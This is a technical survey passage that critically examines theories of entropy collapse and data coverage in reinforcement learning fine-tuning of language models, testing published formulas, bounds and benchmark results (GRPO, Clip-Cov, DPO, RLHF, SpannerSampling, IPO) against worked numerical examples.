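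Hao and colleagues' estimate ranks the changes in entropy fairly well, but a straight-line fit to it accounts for only 15% to 18% of their variance. The paper also calls the estimate exceptionally precise, reporting mean squared errors of 0.0004 to 0.0008, which are root-mean-square errors of 0.02 to 0.03 nats. With the learning rate as written, below $10^{-4}$, the formula can predict only far smaller changes, so predicting no change would have scored about as well. How far a transformer's logits move depends on its gradients and on the Adam optimizer, so the tabular $\eta$ isn't the learning rate that developers set. Unless $\eta$ is measured separately, the theory doesn't predict the size of the change in entropy.

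Some of the error has nothing to do with shared weights. Hao and colleagues ignore how an update changes the logits of tokens that the model didn't sample, although even a tabular policy changes them. For a sampled token $a$, the full tabular result when $\rho=1$ is

$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{\eta A}{L}\Big[\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H)-\sum_b\pi_b^2(\log\pi_b+H)\Big].$$

Leaving out the sum can give the predicted change in entropy the wrong sign. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model samples the second in a correct answer. The shorter estimate predicts a small fall in entropy, but entropy rises because the two highest probabilities move closer together.

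Researchers still use the tabular assumption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, state it openly and call the predicted change a "diagnostic quantity". They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added up the predicted changes at each step. The total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, when entropy fell sharply from about 0.25, and then approached zero as entropy levelled off. The predictions matched the timing of the entropy loss, but again this doesn't test whether they match its size. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the natural-gradient version to reason about the direction of the change, and *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) uses the covariance to compare clipping rules.

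### Changing the tokens to test the direction

The sign of $\Omega$ depends on the advantage and on whether the token is likely or unlikely in its context:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Wrong answer | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Hao and colleagues tested each case during training, counting tokens with probability above 0.8 as likely and those below 0.2 as unlikely. They removed a random 10% of the tokens from an entropy-lowering case, or doubled the weight of 10% from an entropy-raising case. All four interventions left entropy higher than in ordinary GRPO. The opposite changes lowered it, and changing more tokens made the effects larger. This is the best evidence for the predicted direction, because they altered the updates instead of comparing two curves that both flatten out, and shared weights evidently don't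 cancel the average effect.

Clipping provides similar evidence. The upper limit mostly stops unlikely tokens in correct answers from gaining probability, so loosening it should raise entropy. Loosening the lower limit lets unlikely tokens in wrong answers lose more probability, which should reduce entropy. Jin and colleagues found both effects. Ordinary GRPO, with both limits at 0.2, had an entropy of 0.018. Loosening the upper limit to 0.28 gave 0.539, and loosening the lower one by the same amount gave 0.016. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the tabular derivation to clipping, and its conclusion agrees with these results.

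The original formula, which leaves out clipping, fails when rewards are random. A random reward is unrelated to the token's probability, so the covariance is zero on average and the formula predicts constant entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that entropy changed. They attribute the failure partly to the higher-order terms that the formula drops, but mainly to clipping, which lowered entropy in their experiments.

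Even rounding can reverse the direction in which entropy changes. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to the 16-bit format bfloat16. Petrenko and colleagues show that this biases $\rho$ upward, so it reaches the upper limit too often and the lower one too rarely. Qwen3-8B lost entropy on AppWorld under DAPO, even though DAPO's loose upper limit should raise it. After the researchers removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose instead. This fits the theory of clipping, but applying that theory to the published algorithm would have predicted the wrong direction for the original run.

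### Do the interventions work for the reason given?

Cui and colleagues built two methods on their batch score. Clip-Cov discards the gradients of a few tokens, 0.02% of the total, chosen at random from those with scores between 1 and 5. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the highest-scoring tokens. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO, looser upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
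|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

After entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and the model's performance.

Their explanation emphasizes likely tokens with high advantages, but those tokens can't have the highest batch scores. A token's log-probability is at most zero, so it can exceed the batch average by no more than about the average entropy. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO's advantage is at most $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. At an average entropy of 0.37 nats, the starting value for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a token in a correct answer can therefore score at most about 1, the bottom of Clip-Cov's range. The top 0.02% of tokens in Cui and colleagues' first training step averaged 5.65. A token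 in a correct answer could score that high only if the average entropy were above 2.1 nats, so these scores almost certainly come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, where both factors are negative. Clip-Cov probably preserves entropy mainly by keeping those tokens from losing more probability. The tabular theory predicts that this would also preserve entropy, but by a different mechanism from restraining confident, correct choices.

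Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding a control that randomly discarded a small share of the tokens with positive advantages. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random positive-advantage tokens discarded | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
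| Entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Only advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Only advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

Clip-Cov didn't improve average accuracy here, and random discarding did about as well. Choosing tokens by their batch score may have helped pass@64, but three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so a few problems could account for much of the difference. Training only on advantages of zero or below kept by far the most entropy but reduced average accuracy, so more entropy isn't always better. The last two rows support Jin and colleagues' main claim that tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse.

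Hao and colleagues used their own estimate in a method called STEER, which gives less weight to tokens with large predicted changes in entropy in either direction. STEER averaged 48.6 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.2 for GRPO, 45.7 for Clip-Cov and 44.4 for KL-Cov. On Qwen2.5-14B, STEER scored 45.2 and GRPO 42.9, while Clip-Cov did worse than GRPO, at 41.2. The better estimate may explain STEER's lead, but reducing the weight of some updates could also steady training in ways unrelated to entropy. Assigning the same weights to tokens at random would distinguish between these explanations.

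Developers can also keep more entropy without a formula. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch, lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO with one update per batch lost considerably less. Their explicit entropy controls improved on GRPO and DAPO, but their best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one, came from Qwen3-32B trained with plain RLOO at the better numerical precision.

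*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some entropy collapses but did not prevent them. In other runs, low entropy occurred alongside useful sharpening, and one run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. The paper advises developers to consider entropy together with validation results.

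## Coverage and the amount of data needed

A policy can learn to favor a good response only if that response, or something that shares its features, appears in the data. Theorems for log-linear policies make this precise, and experiments on language models mostly find effects in the direction the theorems predict. For example, methods that sample from the current policy usually beat methods that don't. But with realistic numbers of features, the theorems guarantee a good policy only after billions of labels or more, so they can't be used to estimate how much data a language model needs.

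### How to measure coverage

Foster and colleagues measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers also call such ratios concentrability coefficients. $C$ is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a good one. If the comparisons came from another source, the distribution of the data replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the ratio.

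Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta=0.1$:

| Reference probability of the good response | Probability at the optimum | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 | 957 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 21,552 |

Because the KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move, $C$ can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest reward gap. Here that bound is about 22,026. In the last row, even the optimal policy produces the good response only 2% of the time.

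This ratio is too strict for a log-linear policy, which can learn about a response it has never seen. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example with three responses whose features are $[1,0]$, $[\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$ and $[0,1]$. The reference policy has weights $[1,1]$, so all three are equally likely. Suppose people compare only the second and third responses, and prefer the second. DPO then moves the weights along $[1,-1]$:

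| Weights | First response | Second (preferred) | Third (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1,1]$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $[2,0]$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The data never contains the first response, so the probability ratio is infinite, but the comparisons cover the only direction in which the three responses differ. Both compared responses lose probability, which is the right outcome if the reward is linear in these features, because the first response is then the best. If the first response were the worst, the comparisons would contain no evidence of it.

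### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly unless the data covers every policy that DPO might return. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero. DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the other two. The gap between their rewards is still right, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But at $\beta=0.1$, this error leaves each of those two responses with only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its correct probability. The missing 10% goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and the regularized objective is minus infinity.

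RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference, so the data needs to cover only policies within that distance. Let $C_{\text{all}}$ be the largest probability ratio for any policy in the class, and $C_{\text{near}}$ the largest for any policy near the reference. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\epsilon_r$ on the data, the shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\epsilon_r}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\epsilon_r}$ for RLHF.

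A more cautious version of RLHF needs less coverage still. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* analyzes a method that considers every reward function consistent with the data and picks the policy with the best worst case. If one response has an estimated reward of 0.8 give or take 0.05, and another has 0.9 give or take 0.5, the cautious method chooses the first. For a linear reward, its shortfall relative to any chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$ is at most

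$$2\,\Gamma\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^\dagger)-\phi(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\|_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ over the comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $\Gamma$ limits the error in the estimated weights. The norm is large only if $\pi^\dagger$ differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons tested. The data therefore needs to cover one good policy and can leave the others untested. Without the caution, the paper's guarantee requires accurate weights in every direction.

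RLHF as developers usually run it has a KL penalty but no worst-case step. Song and colleagues conjecture that data that covers only a single good policy isn't enough for this form of RLHF. They describe an earlier cautious algorithm as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

The infinite penalty can't occur in a transformer, because a softmax gives every response some probability. But there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so some response must have a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. If a policy in the class could favor that response, $C_{\text{all}}$ would be about $10^{470}$. The ratio of the RLHF policy's probabilities to the reference's can't exceed $e^{2R'/\beta}$, which is about 485 million for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. In theory RLHF has a big advantage, but both numbers are too large to give a useful guarantee.

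### Reward features and policy features

Nika and colleagues allow the reward model and the policy to have different numbers of features, $d_R$ and $d_P$. Apart from an error due to the KL penalty itself, the shortfall in their bounds is roughly $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. A further factor multiplies each bound and grows if the comparisons barely test some direction. This table leaves out that factor and all other constants, and uses 4,096 features for both and $\beta=0.1$:

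| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 4.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 409,600 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.064 | 0.041 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in this setting, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The two bounds cross at $n=d/\beta^2$. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they say is usual for language models, and that DPO does better when data is plentiful.

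That conclusion can't be right when the reward model and the policy use the same features. Both methods then solve the same logistic regression and return the same policy, unless the limits on the size of the weights interfere. The policy's error is the same either way, so the gap in the table comes from the proofs. The result is more believable when a reward needs far fewer features than the policy that maximizes it, because learning the reward first should then take less data. The experiment in which explicit reward models beat DPO by more as the data shrank fits this, but it didn't test either rate.

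The omitted constants are also large. The RLHF bound includes a factor of $2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F}$, where $F$ is the maximum length of the reward's weight vector. This factor is 9.5 for $F=1$ and about 22,000 for $F=5$. Including it with $F=1$ would raise the RLHF entry at 409,600 comparisons from 0.10 to 0.95.

The bounds also cover rewards that aren't linear in the features, provided the policy class still contains the optimum. RLHF then has an additional error of up to twice the reward's distance from its best linear fit, and more data doesn't remove it. DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering $\beta$ as $n$ grows.

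### Labels and computation

Coverage can affect both how many responses someone must label with a reward and how many the model must generate. Online DPO uses labels for responses sampled from its current policy. According to a result that Foster and colleagues cite, it can need at least about $\min\{C,e^{R/\beta}\}$ labels even when there are few features. XPO, an algorithm from 2024, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO objective. It needs only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ labels to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, however poor the coverage. But the bonus makes the objective nonconvex, and nobody knew how to minimize it efficiently.

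Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage still has a cost in computation. They hide one high-reward response among many. An algorithm can search for weights that make this response likely, which takes exponentially many tries in $d$, or it can sample from the reference policy about $C$ times until the response appears. If rewards are at most 1, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must generate at least about

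$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\big\}$$

responses in the worst case.

This lower bound is small for a policy that uses a final hidden state as its features. With $d=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.1$, it can't exceed $e^5$, or about 150 responses. For the same $d$, its highest possible value is $e^8$, or about 3,000, at $\beta=1/16$. Generating 3,000 responses to a prompt is practical, so the theorem rules out very little in this case. With 8 billion features and $\beta=0.01$, the first two terms are at least $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, so $C$ limits the bound instead.

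Their algorithm SpannerSampling keeps the number of labels low by generating many responses and labelling few of them:

1. It samples pairs of responses from the reference policy and computes the difference between their features. It asks for rewards only if that difference points in a direction that the pairs collected so far don't cover well.
2. It fits a linear reward to the labels, then samples from the reference policy and keeps responses with a probability that rises with their estimated reward. In directions that are still uncertain, it treats the estimated reward as zero. It labels the new responses, refits and repeats.

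If rewards are at most 1 and $\epsilon\le\beta$, this takes about $d^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ labels, and the number of generated responses is about $C/\beta^2$ times the square of the number of labels. Theorists call this efficient because both counts are polynomial. With $d=4{,}096$, $\beta=\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=10$, it comes to about $3\times10^{21}$ responses. The lower bound for the same case is at most 10, and nearly all response counts of practical interest lie between the two.

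Another theorem in the paper shows that, under a standard hardness assumption, no algorithm that draws every response from a log-linear policy can be efficient in both labels and computation. Online DPO and XPO are algorithms of this kind. The theorem does not apply to SpannerSampling, because it filters responses after generating them. The proof builds its hard case from a logic problem, and ordinary prompts may be much easier.

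Coverage at each token can be far better than coverage over whole responses. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token response, the ratio is 2 at each token but $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the whole response. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to be log-linear at every token, a condition that fails in their two-token example.

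### Putting numbers into the bounds

Ignoring constants, XPO's requirement of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ reward labels comes to about 1.7 billion when $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=4{,}096$, the size of a typical final hidden state. If the features are instead the gradients of a model with 8 billion weights, the requirement is $6.4\times10^{21}$ labels, which is useless as a guide. Since fine-tuning works with far fewer labels, either the worst case is very unlike real text or $d$ is the wrong measure of complexity.

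A better measure may be the effective dimension, which counts only the directions in which the features vary noticeably. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization, it is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}.$$

A direction with $\lambda_i$ much larger than $\lambda$ counts as nearly one, and a direction with much smaller variation counts as nearly zero. The total depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues fall. For 8 billion features and $\lambda=10^{-4}$:

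| Eigenvalues | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | $d_{\text{eff}}^2/\epsilon^2$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/i^2$ | 157 | 2.5 million |
| $1/i$ | 136,000 | $1.8\times10^{12}$ |

Bounds for kernel methods often depend on $d_{\text{eff}}$ rather than $d$, but Foster and colleagues state their theorems in terms of $d$, so replacing $d$ with $d_{\text{eff}}$ in those theorems would need its own proof.

None of the works discussed here measured the effective dimension of the gradients in a preference dataset, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Kowsher and Chen found that a few directions dominate their hidden-state kernels, but their measure mostly ignores the many small eigenvalues that can make $d_{\text{eff}}$ large. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model in which a fraction of the features was enough. The same fraction of 4,096 features would be 172 to 307, which corresponds to about 3 to 9 million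 labels by the same formula. By contrast, even a rough approximation of logit matrices may need a rank in the thousands.

For 100,000 labels to guarantee $\epsilon=0.1$, the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ would have to be about 32. Researchers could check whether it is that small by computing the gradient difference for each preference pair and finding the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between these differences. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ levelled off at a few dozen as they added pairs, the bound would start to be informative.

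### Online and offline data in language models

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on the policy's own samples. HyPO uses no new preference labels, so any gain must come from restraining the policy where the data is silent. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
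|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The result supports the proposed mechanism, though the standard deviations between seeds were up to 2.5 points. A larger $\beta$ or fewer training steps would also have kept DPO closer to the reference, so comparing DPO and HyPO at the same KL divergence would be a sharper test. HyPO still had a lower win rate than earlier work reported for PPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, HyPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from DPO's 28.4% to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

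More recent experiments also favor online data, including Swamy and colleagues' summarization study and the on-policy DPO runs on Safe-RLHF. Coverage explains part of this pattern. Even when all the comparisons come from the SFT model, DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody compared, which explains why online training still helped Swamy and colleagues' models in that setting. Coverage also fits the much smaller gap they found between online and offline training for two-word summaries, where there are far fewer unseen responses.

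But the gap also disappeared with ROUGE-L as the reward, and coverage alone doesn't explain this, since changing the reward doesn't shrink the space of unseen responses. The paper's explanation, that judging can be simpler than writing, does account for it. Even when the data covers every response, a misspecified DPO policy can still end up worse than its reference.

### Does pass@k predict what reinforcement learning can learn?

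If the base model gives a problem's one correct answer with probability $p$, and the optimal policy nearly always gives it, then $C$ is about $1/p$. The base model's pass@k reaches about 63% when $k$ equals $C$, so pass@k is a practical way to estimate coverage on problems with checkable answers.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of post-training and of Best-of-N, which samples several responses and keeps the best. It also proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss. This would explain why cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of later performance, and suggests developers should choose base models by pass@k instead.

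The usual RLVR methods explore passively, so poor coverage should slow them down. With groups of 16 responses, it takes about 63 groups on average to find a correct answer if each response has probability $p=0.001$ of being correct, and about 62,500 if $p=10^{-6}$. Nguyen and colleagues' RLVR runs progressed slowly on hard problems, which fits the direction of this prediction but does not confirm the size of the slowdown.

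Pass@k may still be a poor guide to the limit of what a model can learn. It describes each problem separately, as if the policy were tabular. In a transformer, training on easier problems can raise $p$ on a harder one before the model has ever solved it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can fail 128 attempts in a row at a problem it sometimes solves. When a model later learns an "unsolved" problem, it may therefore have been able to solve it occasionally before training. To test the prediction, researchers could estimate $p$ from many thousands of samples per problem, train on each problem alone, and check whether the number of responses needed grows in proportion to $1/p$. They could then train on all the problems together to measure how much shared features help.

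### Exploration bonuses from hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the log-linear theory's measure of novelty to real language models. Its method, RepExp, uses a model's own hidden states as features and scores a new response by how poorly earlier ones cover its direction. A standard form of this score, called an elliptical bonus, is

$$b(h)=h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_jh_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h,$$

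where $h_j$ are the features of earlier responses. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the model has already written nine responses with features $[1,0]$. A tenth like them gets a bonus of 0.1, a response with features $[0,1]$ gets 1, and one with $[0.6,0.8]$ gets 0.68.

The paper uses these bonuses in two ways and reports significant improvements. At inference time, RepExp selects a varied subset of a model's responses, much as SpannerSampling selects what to label. During reinforcement learning, RepExp adds the bonus to the reward. All exploration then comes from the policy being trained, and for log-linear policies, methods of this kind can't be efficient in the worst case. If the method works well anyway, the worst case is probably rare in practice.

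Success with these bonuses shows that distances between hidden states capture useful differences between responses. It isn't evidence for the $d^2$ rate, and it doesn't require the features to stay fixed, since the method could recompute them as the model changes. A closer test of the theory would measure how many labels RepExp saves over random sampling with representations of different effective dimension.

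### Squared loss and logistic loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, did something rare in this literature and estimated some of the constants in their own bound. For a policy whose expected loss is within $\epsilon_L$ of the minimum, they prove

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_L}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon_L}{c}}+\frac{e^{M}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon_L}{c}.$$

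Here $C$ is a coverage constant for the optimal policy, defined through reward errors so that shared features can keep it small. The constant $c$ is the curvature of the loss, and $M$ limits how far the log-probability gap between two responses can move from the reference.

This bound requires coverage of only the optimal policy. It doesn't contradict the result that DPO needs much more coverage, because Agarwal and colleagues also require every policy to give every response a probability of at least $e^{-M/4}$. This rules out a reference policy that gives some response zero probability. Poor coverage still makes the bound larger, through the factor $e^M$.

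Agarwal and colleagues' theory favors squared loss, used by a DPO variant called IPO, over DPO's logistic loss. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while logistic loss flattens as the gap between two responses widens. To test this, they trained a T5 model with 770 million weights to summarize Reddit posts and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries. Both losses improved the summaries at first, but quality with logistic loss peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while quality with squared loss stayed high throughout the 20,000 steps. As they had predicted, measuring gaps relative to the reference policy also worked slightly but consistently better than leaving the reference out, though this was clear only with squared loss.

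The estimates of $M$ and $c$ come from the last batch of training. With the reference policy included, logistic loss had $M\approx73.2$ and $c\approx0.00066$, while squared loss had $M\approx4.7$ and $c=2.0$. These values of the curvature $c$ omit a factor of $\beta^2$. Restoring it gives about $6.6\times10^{-6}$ for logistic loss and 0.5 for squared loss, which makes the contrast larger.

If we assume perfect coverage ($C=1$) and $\epsilon_L=0.01$, the bound is about 1.4 nats for squared loss and $5\times10^{34}$ nats for logistic loss. This ranks the two losses correctly, but the logistic-loss figure has no practical meaning. Even the squared-loss figure is too optimistic, because $M$ should apply to every possible response, while the estimate is an average over one batch. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, some response must have a log-probability below −1,082, so $M$ would have to be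 at least 4,300.

The experiment is good evidence that squared loss is safer for long training on a fixed dataset, but weaker evidence that curvature is the reason. With one label per pair, logistic loss always rewards a wider gap, whereas squared loss has a finite target of $1/\beta$, or 2 nats at the $\beta=0.5$ used here. That difference alone could prevent the collapse. The estimates of $M$ and $c$ also come from the end of training, after the logistic runs had failed, so they can't be used to predict the collapse. Estimating both at step 1,000 across many runs would test whether they predict which runs later fail.
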